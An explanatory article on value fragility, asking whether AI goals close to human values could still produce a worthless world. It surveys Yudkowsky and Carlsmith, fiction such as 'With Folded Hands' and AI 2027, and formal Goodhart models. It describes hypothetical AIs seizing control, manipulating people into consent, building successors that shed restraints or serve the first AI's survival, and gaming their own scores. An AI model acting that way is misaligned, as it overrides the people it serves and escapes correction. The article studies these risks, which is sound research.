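# Can nearly human values produce an alien world? Maximization, reflection and succession

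## How goals close to human values are said to produce an alien world

AI alignment is the problem of giving artificial intelligence goals that people would be glad to see it pursue. Many arguments that alignment will fail start with an AI that has bizarre goals; the usual example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Another argument starts with an AI whose goals are almost right. It relies on value fragility, the claim that a future intensely optimized for one value system is worth little by the standards of a slightly different one. If the claim is true, an AI could care about nearly everything people care about and still create a world they would not recognize as good.

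Suppose an AI wants people to be happy but has a slightly wrong idea of happiness. It has learned from human examples that happiness includes the feeling of being loved, of having helped a friend and of having discovered something, but not that the lover, the friend and the discovery should exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a mind with this gap in *Value is Fragile* (2009). The gap barely matters in daily life, because the dependable way to give someone the feeling of having helped a friend is to let them help one. The AI has near-miss values, which are goals that agree with human values in ordinary cases but differ in some respect.

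One route from here to a bad world is maximization. If the AI gains far more power and a far wider choice of actions, some of those actions will produce the feelings directly, in brains or in simulated minds, using a fraction of the resources that real friendships need. The AI will score those actions higher, and the future will fill with minds that feel they are making discoveries but make none. The AI will still have the goal that made it a useful assistant, and only its range of options will have grown.

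Reflection might also lead the AI to produce an alien world. Early on, the AI may have a mix of attitudes rather than a single goal. It may favour good moods, avoid deceiving people, and prefer real company to fake. In working through conflicts between these attitudes, it may conclude that honesty and real company mattered only because they made people feel good, and drop them wherever they do not. This is value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. There may be nothing outside the AI to correct the mistake. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" against a false prediction, but not against a goal that fits the familiar test cases and goes wrong on a wider range of cases.

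An AI could also leave its own values unchanged and build a successor, meaning another AI that it trains, designs or supplies with training data. If the AI in the example grades its successor's work, the successor learns about happiness from those grades rather than from people, which can add a new error to the old one. The successor may also inherit none of the scruples that restrained the first AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith mentions an AI that is averse to lying for its goal but creates a second AI that lies for it. He adds that if developers can stop an AI from resisting shutdown, they can plausibly stop it from creating such a successor too.

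Reflection and succession change an AI's goal, and maximization determines how much harm the change does. An AI whose idea of happiness had drifted slightly would do little harm if it kept helping to run hospitals in the ordinary way instead of trying to maximize happiness.

### Searching hard on a slightly wrong score

The AI's idea of happiness is a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in that a system optimizes in place of what people really want. Exam marks, for example, are a fair proxy for learning until teachers start drilling students for the exam.

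Writers on the subject usually describe goals with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent that maximizes the function takes whichever action it expects to score best. Nobody has written down such a function for human beings, and Carlsmith worries that the discussion relies too heavily on the concept, since a smart and effective agent need not have one consistent utility function that stays fixed over time. The notation is still convenient for comparing two sets of preferences over the same outcomes.

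Optimization pressure is how widely and how hard a process searches for the options that score best on its goal. A committee choosing among ten hospital budgets applies very little. A system that could compare every arrangement of matter that an advanced technology could produce, and then build the one that scored best, would apply an enormous amount.

Extremal Goodhart is the closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument that optimization pressure turns a small error into a large one. It is a variant of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. In extremal Goodhart, a proxy fails because hard optimization reaches situations where its usual link to the true goal no longer holds. Let T be the true score of an outcome and P the slightly wrong one.

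1. Over familiar outcomes T and P rise and fall together, so an agent that picks the outcome with the highest P also gets a high T.
2. A powerful optimizer searches a far larger space, and somewhere in that space the correlation breaks down.
3. Once it has broken down, the fact that an outcome has the highest P of all carries no information about its T. The best estimate of its T is then the average over the whole space.
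4. A random arrangement of matter is worth next to nothing to anyone, so that average is very low.

The third step is the most open to challenge. If the correlation only weakens, the outcome with the highest P may still have a fairly high T, and a small error would not lose all of the value. Carlsmith calls his statement of the argument imprecise and says it needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks. In 2025, he wrote that he had not yet seen a rigorous version of the theoretical case for value fragility.

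### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2009

*Value is Fragile* is the usual reference for the idea, but Yudkowsky's thesis there is narrower, and comes with less argument, than its reputation suggests. He claims that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals". By metamorals he seems to mean the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals. He argues that a change for the better needs some criterion of improvement, and that ours exists only in human brains.

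In his argument, an "alien world" is worthless, not just unfamiliar. He would consider a future good even if its beings looked nothing like us, had pleasures he could not share and pursued objectives he could not understand, provided that a chain of inheritance connected their values to human ones. If that chain breaks, he expects a dull future whose loss nobody would mourn.

He claims that human value has several dimensions and that, for more than one of them, losing that dimension alone would empty the future of value, though not every such loss would do so. His examples are a mind without the wish that feelings have real objects, a mind without boredom, and a mind that places no value on conscious experience, though he is not quite sure the last is possible. Each of these minds lacks an entire component of human value. As Carlsmith reports, the AI researcher Katja Grace has pointed out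 that these are rather specific ways of being "slightly different". The 2009 cases do not settle what would happen with an AI that keeps every component but has each a little off.

Elsewhere Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, which Carlsmith quotes. He asks the reader to imagine an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, 1,000 bytes long, and predicts that the value an AI creates falls off rapidly as the specification mutates. This claim covers small errors in any direction, and the example of the AI with the slightly wrong idea of happiness would depend on it.

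The 2009 essay also contains little argument. Yudkowsky says that the defence would run through 75% of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and that he will "just deliver the conclusion". His examples are also awkward. Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including several of his friends, endorse a future of blissful experience without contact with reality. They might change their minds on reflection. If not, either that future is not empty by human standards or those friends are, relative to Yudkowsky, not so different from a machine that makes paperclips.

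### Fragile values and divergent reflection

That last difficulty combines two questions that Carlsmith separated in 2024. Both concern an agent's values on reflection, meaning the values it would endorse after thinking longer, learning more and removing inconsistencies.

He defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents, A and B, have slightly different values on reflection, a future optimized very intensely for A's values will by default be quite low in value by B's. In symbols, let V_A(w) be the value of a world w by A's values, let w_A be the world that maximizes V_A, and define V_B and w_B in the same way. The claim is then that V_B(w_A) is far below V_B(w_B), even though V_A and V_B nearly agree about familiar worlds. The definition is symmetric, so if people would find the AI's best world nearly worthless, the AI would find theirs nearly worthless too.

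The other claim, which Carlsmith calls extremely non-convergent reflection, is that two agents who begin with slightly different desires and ethical convictions would still endorse at least somewhat different values after reflection. This claim concerns where values come from and does not involve optimizing the world.

Either can hold without the other. For example, two people might both think that only pleasure matters but disagree a little about which pleasures are best.

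- They reflect for a long time and reach exactly the same view. A machine with a marginally different conception of pleasure then fills the galaxies with something that both of them regard as waste. Value is fragile here, yet reflection has converged.
- They never agree, but each thinks the other's favourite pleasure is nearly as good as their own. Reflection has failed to converge and it hardly matters, because value is not fragile.

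Both claims must hold for Carlsmith to get what he calls real-world divergence, in which two parties whose psychologies differ slightly at the start would, by default, each create an optimized future that the other finds close to worthless. He raises this possibility for classical utilitarians, who might split on reflection into camps with rival conceptions of optimal pleasure. The argument is not specific to machines, so if it counts against a nearly human AI, it may also count against many humans.

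For the AI with the wrong idea of happiness, the distinction means reflection could repair its values as easily as ruin them. If a wide range of starting points leads to the same values, and the AI starts within that range, thinking harder would make it see that the friend ought to exist. Carlsmith is not convinced that the characters that today's AI systems display are far outside the human range in this respect.

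The danger from maximization does not depend on reflection. Carlsmith considers an AI that optimizes very hard for paperclips, although it would have chosen staples had it reflected. The AI has made a mistake by its own standards, but that leaves people no better off. He therefore offers a revised definition of value fragility that drops the words "on reflection" and compares any two slightly different value systems. However, unreflective values may contradict one another, and it is not obvious what it would mean to optimize very hard for contradictory values.

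### Strange drives and small errors

The best-known recent case for AI catastrophe is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a critique of the book, Carlsmith reconstructs its argument as three premises and a conclusion. He then sets out a more general argument that he sees behind it, which he says the book states less explicitly. Carlsmith was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he published the critique, and wrote that he spoke only for himself.

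| Step | The book's argument, as Carlsmith reconstructs it | Carlsmith's general version |
|---|---|---|
| **What training produces (the premise that changes)** | **A complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour** | **Motivations that are not exactly right** |
| What such an AI most wants | A world basically valueless by human standards | The same |
| What a superintelligent AI can do | Take over the world and optimize hard for what it wants | The same |
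| Conclusion | Superintelligence from anything like current techniques ends in a valueless world | Superintelligence ends in a valueless world |

The substitution in the top row makes that premise much easier to accept. Whether training produces alien drives is open to dispute, and Carlsmith himself is unsure, partly because AI systems begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing. But hardly anyone would claim that training gets an AI's motivations exactly right. The substitution also makes the premise in the next row harder to accept. In the book's argument, an AI with alien drives has a valueless favourite world, which is believable enough. In the general version, the same must be true of an AI with any flaw at all, including the one whose values only leave out that friends should be real. This claim is value fragility, and the general argument fails without it.

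In the classic argument, as Carlsmith presents it, even a superintelligence with exactly the right long-term values would take control, because control is useful for almost any long-term goal. The future would then turn out well. How close an AI's values are to human ones therefore mainly affects how good or bad a takeover would be for people. It could also affect whether an AI attempts a takeover when success is doubtful, since an AI that expects nothing of value from a human-run future has less to lose. This reasoning assumes a system that optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes, which Carlsmith thinks developers can and should avoid building.

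His reading of the book fits its wording. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), reproduces more than a dozen passages from it. In them Yudkowsky and Soares predict that companies will get "AIs that want weird and surprising stuff instead" of what they trained for, that what AIs really want "will bear little resemblance to anything nice", and that AI development ends in a superintelligence with "strange and alien preferences". The questions in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* include what is so bad about AIs having strange preferences. This wording describes goals that are alien from the start. In another passage Hanson reproduces, however, Yudkowsky and Soares warn of an AI "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience" once it has the power, which sounds more like a near miss. Sucralose is a sweetener that satisfies the taste for sugar but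 supplies almost no energy, so it passes one test for sugar and fails another.

In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the book does not rely heavily on his old fragility thesis because, with technology this poor, "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss". An AI that cared about love, happiness and novelty but not music and freedom would be a close miss. He expects instead that some terms of the AI's utility function will come out roughly right on the training examples, but that the outcome that maximizes them outside those examples will be nowhere near what its designers hoped for.

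The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. The AI that wanted people to be happy could also fairly be described as roughly right on familiar cases but with a terrible optimum. How many terms an AI gets right, and how nearly, is a matter of degree. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks fits either diagnosis.

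## Thought experiments and stories about nearly right values

Jack Williamson published a story about robots with nearly right values in 1947, and most of the best-known cases since then have also been fiction or thought experiments. The errors in them take different forms. An omission means the AI lacks some component of human value. A wrong weight means it gives a component too much or too little priority. A false match means it applies a human value to something people would not accept as an instance of it, as if a recording of applause could satisfy a wish to be admired. One error can fit more than one of these descriptions, but the description chosen affects how slight the error seems.

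### Minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of human value and lacks only boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It looks for the best experience it can create, and once it finds one, it has no reason to create any other kind. It replays that experience for the rest of time, across all the space it can reach. A person might be delighted to live through it once. The mind's values are wrong by omission, and they produce an alien world through maximization, since its goal never changes.

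An AI without boredom might still acquire a substitute, because boredom is useful. Any agent that has to do science or build spacecraft needs to try new things, or it will get stuck repeating its first idea. But this gives it a reason to explore only while the search is likely to be worth the effort. After that, it does better to keep using the best option it has found, and Yudkowsky expects most maximizers to spend nearly all their time doing that. People, by contrast, want some variety even when they already know what they like best.

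Human boredom is also hard to copy exactly. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* points out that people would not want to get bored with breathing, even though they repeat the same motions for decades. An AI might get bored of slightly the wrong things and be satisfied with a billion replays of the same experience that differ only in the colour of the curtains. That would be a smaller error than having no boredom at all, so it is a better test of whether small errors are fatal.

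In another of Yudkowsky's cases, the AI values everything people value except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the error would lead to this future. One possible explanation is that conscious minds take more resources to run than unconscious machinery that does the same work, so an AI that was indifferent between them would build the machinery. How bad the result is depends partly on how closely moral importance is tied to consciousness, which is disputed. Carlsmith knows people who think the tie is much weaker than Yudkowsky does, though he describes their view as more fringe.

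*In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of values, and Yudkowsky says that losing any one item on the list would eliminate most of the expected value of the future. He adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few things, "we might even want to be friends". This is in tension with the idea that any small error is fatal, because such a species would presumably lack or distort many other human values, yet he might still want to befriend it. A few components may account for most of the value, in which case errors elsewhere might be survivable. However, we could want to befriend a species without approving of a universe it had optimized.

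People easily leave things out when they put a wish into words. *Value is Complex and Fragile* tells the story of the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless device that makes a chosen outcome more probable. A user in a wheelchair asks it to get their mother out of a burning building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The user undoes this and tries again with explosions ruled out, but she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After a dozen more attempts, the user specifies that she must be sitting unharmed in a nearby chair within ten minutes. Thirteen firemen rush in and one brings her out, but the others die or suffer crippling injuries. The paper concludes that no wish is safe if it contains less than an entire human value system.

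The Outcome Pump needs such a long wish because it has no values of its own. An AI that had learned most human values would already care about the firemen. The story illustrates how a search exploits whatever a goal leaves out, but such an AI's values would leave out far less than the first wish did.

Each of these cases removes something entirely, so Katja Grace's doubt that such errors are slight applies to all of them. Leaving the flour out of a cake is a bigger error than using ten grams too little.

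### Protection from harm, and ponies

Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which appeared in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), begins with values that most people would want a machine to have. Black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers with the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every household a free trial. They ask Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, to sign over his business, since people no longer need to look after themselves. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over and, instead of punishing him, explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

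The humanoids apply the same reasoning to everything else. They forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. People who resent this protection are given brain surgery, after which they neither want to resist nor remember resisting, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*. Their inventor, Sledge, built the humanoids to help humanity after his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them and fails, and after surgery he announces that he is happy. Underhill rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

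The humanoids' main error is a wrong weight. Their motto includes obedience, but they put protection first whenever the two conflict. The motto also omits freedom and ambition. The surgery adds a false match, because a man who has lost the memory of his own life counts as happy. The harm comes through maximization. Nobody revises the directive, and the damage grows as the humanoids gain the power to apply it to more activities and planets.

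In "Friendship is Optimal", a novella published online in 2012 by a writer who uses the name Iceman, a games company builds an AI to run an online world based on the television series *My Little Pony*. The AI's goal is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It learns what each person cares about and provides a great deal of it, but always in this form. It persuades people to have their minds moved into a simulation, where they live as ponies. It needs each person's consent, but it is free to manipulate them into giving it. Eventually it converts the Earth into computers to run the simulation.

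This is another wrong weight, because a detail that should have been optional outranks everything else, and maximization again produces the outcome. Yet the inhabitants of the simulation are mostly content, and a reader could reasonably prefer their world to the one the humanoids create. If so, the story describes a near miss that keeps much of its value under enormous optimization pressure, contrary to what value fragility predicts. This is probably because the AI's goal refers to each person's own values instead of listing them. Its makers did not have to remember to include boredom, since anyone who wants variety will get it, within the limits of life as a pony.

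### The creatures at the end of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps using an AI called Agent-4 despite warning signs, and in mid-2030 a descendant of that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Laboratories, data centres and particle colliders then cover the Earth. Human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, sit in imitation offices, looking at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

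Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say which of Agent-4's drives the creatures satisfy. One can guess that training rewarded Agent-4 when people liked its work, and that it came to want something like approval. During training, only people could supply it. Once Agent-4's successors can engineer a creature that approves of everything, they can satisfy the drive with approval that reflects no real judgement.

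Agent-4's values as a whole are not a near miss, however. A footnote describes its goals as a "complicated kludgy mess" that amounted to doing impressive research, gaining knowledge and resources, and increasing its own power. It followed the Spec, the company's written principles for its AIs, including honesty and harmlessness, only as a means to other ends. The scenario therefore belongs mainly with arguments about goals that are alien from the start, though the approving creatures are the part that most resembles a near miss.

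In AI 2027, the harm arises mainly through succession. Agent-4 has to design the next AI, Agent-5, but cannot easily tell which of its own conflicting preferences are its real goals. It puts off most of the reflection needed to settle this and builds Agent-5 around the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 had treated the Spec much as many chief executives treat industry regulations, but Agent-5 does not care about it at all. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart later design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both and has no rival. Because Agent-5 serves Agent-4 faithfully, the harm comes more from the handovers removing the AIs' remaining restraints than from copying errors.

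### Whether a near miss could be worse than a clean miss

On his website Reducing Suffering, the essayist Brian Tomasik compares near misses with a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people and which doesn't value minds for their own sake. An AI whose goal is close to human values is more likely to fill the universe with the sort of creatures people sympathize with, and they may suffer if it has made a mistake about them. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could therefore prefer the paperclip maximizer. Tomasik credits David Althaus with explaining the idea earlier, in 2014. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) starts from a similar concern, and treats "ill-aligned" AI as a more important worry than human extinction.

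In one of Tomasik's two examples, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds slightly abnormal brains that it counts as happy, and because it is maximizing their number, it fills the universe with minds that endure depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

The other example, SignFlip, is a toy case that he hopes is unrealistic. An AI has a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, but a stray particle or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign. The AI then maximizes −V, creating the worst outcome it can. Specifying V more accurately would make the result worse. Suffering would be far denser here than in MisconfiguredMinds, where it is only a side effect.

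A rough calculation shows why even a remote chance of SignFlip might matter. Let S be the most suffering that the reachable universe could contain, and suppose that the default future contains a millionth of that. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most S/1,000,000. If a sign error has probability p, the expected loss is about pS, which exceeds the greatest possible gain whenever p is above one in a million. If the AI instead promotes something rare that people want more of, such as happiness, the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, because a sign error can destroy only the little happiness that would otherwise exist. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. He has no settled opinion on whether the risk of a sign error makes concern for suffering harmful overall, but he suspects that such concern does good, at least among people able to research these questions.

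Tomasik also draws a curve of near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research. The risk is absent with no research, because developers never aim at human values, and with perfect research, because they succeed. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower it depending on how much has already been done. The curve leaves out every other danger and the large benefits of alignment. Tomasik thinks that work aimed at avoiding near misses would probably do more good than changing the total amount of alignment research.

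The main reply is that each of these outcomes requires a specific error. SignFlip requires developers to get an extraordinarily difficult specification right and then make one particular mistake, which error-correcting memory and independent checks could catch. MisconfiguredMinds requires an AI that wants to create minds, builds them in a way that makes them suffer, and does not care enough about the suffering to stop. Many other errors would lead to fewer minds. For example, an AI that does not value consciousness, the omission Yudkowsky describes, might fill the universe with machinery that cannot suffer.

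Tomasik concedes that many near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience and create much less of it, and perhaps less suffering, than an AI with fully human values would. A near-miss AI might also retain an aversion to the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate minds in pain if the computation were useful. He thinks cases like SignFlip, even if very unlikely, might still make near misses the greater danger, but says he does not know enough to have a firm view.

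*The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even an AI faithful to society's present values could amplify their flaws and make them permanent.

Near misses of this kind happen between people. During the 2016 US presidential election, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign asked its IT staff about a suspicious email to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", though he later said he had meant to type "illegitimate", and the attackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm. Another of his examples is the religious practice of freeing captive animals, which has led traders to trap birds so that buyers can release them. These cases show that a nearly correct message or a kind intention can do more harm than no message or intention at all. They are weak evidence about the odds for AI, and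 Tomasik himself presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes.

### What a story can establish

A single coherent story can refute the claim that something is impossible. Anyone who thinks a machine devoted to human safety could never ruin human life therefore has to find a flaw in Williamson's plot.

A story is much weaker evidence of how likely its ending is, since the writer chooses what happens. Troynovant compares Williamson's motto with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which make the same basic points. Asimov's laws explicitly require a robot to disobey an order if obeying would let a human come to harm, yet in most of his stories the robots remain useful servants. Besides the rules, the outcome depends heavily on how broadly the robots interpret harm and how much power they have, and each author chose both to suit his plot.

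The same is true of forecasts in story form. *AI 2027* branches at a committee vote. In its other ending, the company slows down, and researchers learn to read the reasoning of a more transparent AI and use what they find to train an aligned one. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, but they say they are not particularly attached to this scenario and explored many other branches. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) notes that the many responses to the forecast differ on how likely its scenario is.

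Detail makes such a scenario easier to picture but less probable, because every added event has to occur. The catastrophic ending depends on a 6–4 vote going one way, a monitoring system failing and American and Chinese AIs making a secret bargain. But other events could lead to much the same world, so the fact that one path is improbable doesn't mean the outcome is. An estimate of the danger would have to cover all the errors that training might produce, including those too dull for a story.

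## Formal models of maximizing a slightly wrong goal

Unlike a story, a mathematical model can cover a whole class of errors at once. The modeller specifies the true value of every outcome, a slightly wrong score, and which outcomes an agent can reach, then calculates how much true value remains when the agent picks the outcome with the highest score. The losses range from half a percent of the true value to all of it, and depend more on the kind of error than on its size.

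### Three errors with the same budget

Suppose an agent divides a budget of 100 between two goods, and x units of one and y units of the other have a true value of T = √(xy). Each good is worth more when there is more of the other, and is worth nothing alone. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives T = 50.

An agent with slightly wrong weights might maximize P = x^0.55 · y^0.45 instead. With a formula of this form, the best share of the budget for each good equals its exponent, so the agent buys 55 units of x and 45 of y. The true value is √(55 × 45), or 49.75, a loss of half a percent. The loss is small because T is almost flat near its peak, so moving d units of budget from one good to the other, starting from the peak, lowers T by only about d²/100. The loss grows gradually with larger errors. Weights of 60/40 leave a true value of 49, and weights of 90/10 leave 30.

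If the agent's goal omits y altogether, the agent spends everything on x and the true value is 0. The omission could easily have gone unnoticed beforehand. As long as the two goods come in equal amounts, √(xy) equals x, so a score that counts only x predicts the true value perfectly.

A false match can lose just as much value. Suppose only x has any value, but the agent mistakes a worthless third good, z, for a version of x that is 1% better. It maximizes P = x + 1.01z, buys 100 units of z and produces a true value of 0 instead of 100. If it had rated z 1% below x, it would have bought only x and lost nothing. Yudkowsky's AI that accepts the feeling of friendship in place of friends makes this kind of error, because the feeling takes fewer resources to produce, which has the same effect as a slightly higher rating.

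Whether the last error is slight depends on how one measures it. The agent rates z only 1% above x, but z is worthless, so an outcome with 100 units of z gets a score of 101 and has a true value of 0. An error that stays small for every outcome cannot do this much damage. If P is never more than e away from T, and the agent picks outcome a when the best outcome is b, then T(a) ≥ P(a) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ T(b) − 2e. The agent loses at most 2e, however hard it searches. Near-miss values can therefore cause ruin only if they are close to human values on familiar outcomes but far from them on some other outcome the agent can reach.

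### Picking the best of many options

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates one of them with a basketball team that picks players by height alone.

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. The tallest candidate is probably a good player, but probably not the best one.
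- Extremal Goodhart is the failure at the extremes described earlier. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of informative answers, which tend to be both long and good. A system that learns to prefer length will give longer answers that are no better.
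- In adversarial Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes it, adversaries try to game the proxy. A candidate might put lifts in his shoes. An AI might manipulate its own score, and Gao and colleagues warn that the regularities they measured may break down once AI systems are capable of this.

Regressional Goodhart does little harm by itself. Suppose the true values and scores of a set of options both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. An agent picks the highest-scoring of a million options, which has a score of about 4.9 on average. In this model an option's expected true value is its score times the correlation, so the agent can expect a true value of about 4.4. If it could see true values directly, it could expect about 4.9. With a billion options, the two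 figures rise to about 5.5 and 6.1.

The agent therefore always gets 90% of the possible gain, and searching harder improves the result. An imperfect goal does not have to become fatal under enough optimization pressure. But the model assumes that the correlation is the same among extraordinary options as among ordinary ones, while the extremal Goodhart argument that Carlsmith sketches assumes the opposite. Whether searching harder helps depends on how the errors behave far from the average.

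### Errors with heavy tails

Let the score be U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Very large errors are then rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

A made-up case shows the difference. Let the true value V be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Let the error be at least 1, and let it exceed any larger size s with probability 1/s². The average true value is about 0.9 among options that score above 3, about 0.2 among those above 10, and about 0.02 among those above 100. An error above 100 occurs once in 10,000 options, while a true value of even 10 practically never occurs. A score above 100 is therefore almost always due to the error and gives almost no information about true value.

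Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that V and X are independent, that X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed) and that V has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Under these assumptions, as the threshold for U rises, the average true value of the options above it approaches the average for all options. Conversely, they prove that this average grows without limit if V has no upper limit and the tail of X is thin enough that, as t increases, errors above t + 1 become vanishingly rare compared with errors above t.

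El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores, so raising the score threshold further makes the result worse. The fall from 0.9 to 0.02 in the made-up case is an example of this effect.

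Kwa and colleagues assume in their selection theorems that the error is independent of true value, but they think this is probably false in practice. An AI's mistakes about happiness, for example, may be larger in worlds that contain more happiness. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalizes Goodhart's law without this assumption.

The harm in ending up at the average depends on the options. If they are answers a language model might plausibly give, the average is an ordinary answer, and the only loss is the wasted search. The extremal Goodhart argument reaches its frightening conclusion because its options are all possible arrangements of matter. An agent that starts from the present world and improves it in steps need not end up with anything like a random draw from that set.

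Kwa and colleagues apply their analysis to a common safeguard, in which developers train a language model to get high scores but penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty is usually based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of outputs before and after training. With heavy-tailed scores, a model can raise its average score as much as it likes at almost no penalty. If it changes one output in 100,000 to something that scores a million, the average rises by about 10, although nearly all its outputs are no better than before. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that training would find it, and Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under the standard penalty. A score with an upper limit would prevent the problem.

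To find out whether real systems have heavy-tailed or light-tailed errors, the researchers examined two reward models, which are networks that predict how people would rate a text. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for strings with extreme scores found none above about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary texts. This suggests light-tailed errors, at least in these fairly small models. The researchers warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in the world.

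### When the agent uses up what its goal omits

An agent that acts in the world competes with people's other interests for the same resources, whereas choosing from a list of options leaves the rest of the world unchanged. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why this competition can leave people worse off than before.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a floor, its lowest possible level. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. People's utility increases with every attribute, but they give a robot a proxy that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world continuously, and proxy utility eventually approaches the highest level the constraint allows.

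Their first theorem is that, if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute it counts, so the state would not be final.

Suppose people have already spent 80 of the budget of 100 on 40 units each of x and y, so true value is 40. A robot that cares only about x first spends the remaining 20 on x, which raises true value to 49. It then takes from y until y is gone and true value is 0. People would have been better off without the robot, but anyone who judged it by its early results would have approved of it.

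The second theorem concerns how far utility can fall. Its condition is that, for any level of utility u, the possible states at least as good as u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The condition can hold because of diminishing returns, since each further unit of an attribute brings less utility for the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is potentially disastrous. This means that for any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually drive utility down to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

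That proviso matters a great deal. In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement would get about 7.1 of each and let the other two fall. If they stop at zero, the total is about 14. The loss is substantial but not ruinous, because more revenue can partly make up for less well-being, whereas nothing could make up for the loss of y in the √(xy) example.

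The philosopher Sven Neth makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In his example, true utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best possible total is about 6.6. An agent that maximizes happiness alone gets 4.25 units of it and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, total utility falls. If it started with 2 of each, total utility rises slightly, even though the compactness condition holds. Neth also objects that the condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, arguing that a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

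He replaces the condition with one he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than today's world. Under this condition, an agent that fully maximizes the proxy will leave people worse off than they are now. If an AI's goal omits freedom, for example, the question is whether any world without freedom could be better than the present one. The result still applies only to the long run, with no estimate of how quickly the harm would arrive, and it does not by itself imply that the final world would be worthless.

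The robot can also do good under different rules. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it cannot overoptimize if it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and weighs the others correctly. They also describe people repeatedly replacing the proxy as circumstances change. Each replacement can bring an improvement if the robot wastes no resources, does not change the world faster than people can react, and does not interfere with their ability to correct the robot. Neth replies that people would need to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and that they use proxies because they cannot measure this. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things are getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This rule also depends on an AI that lets people switch it off.

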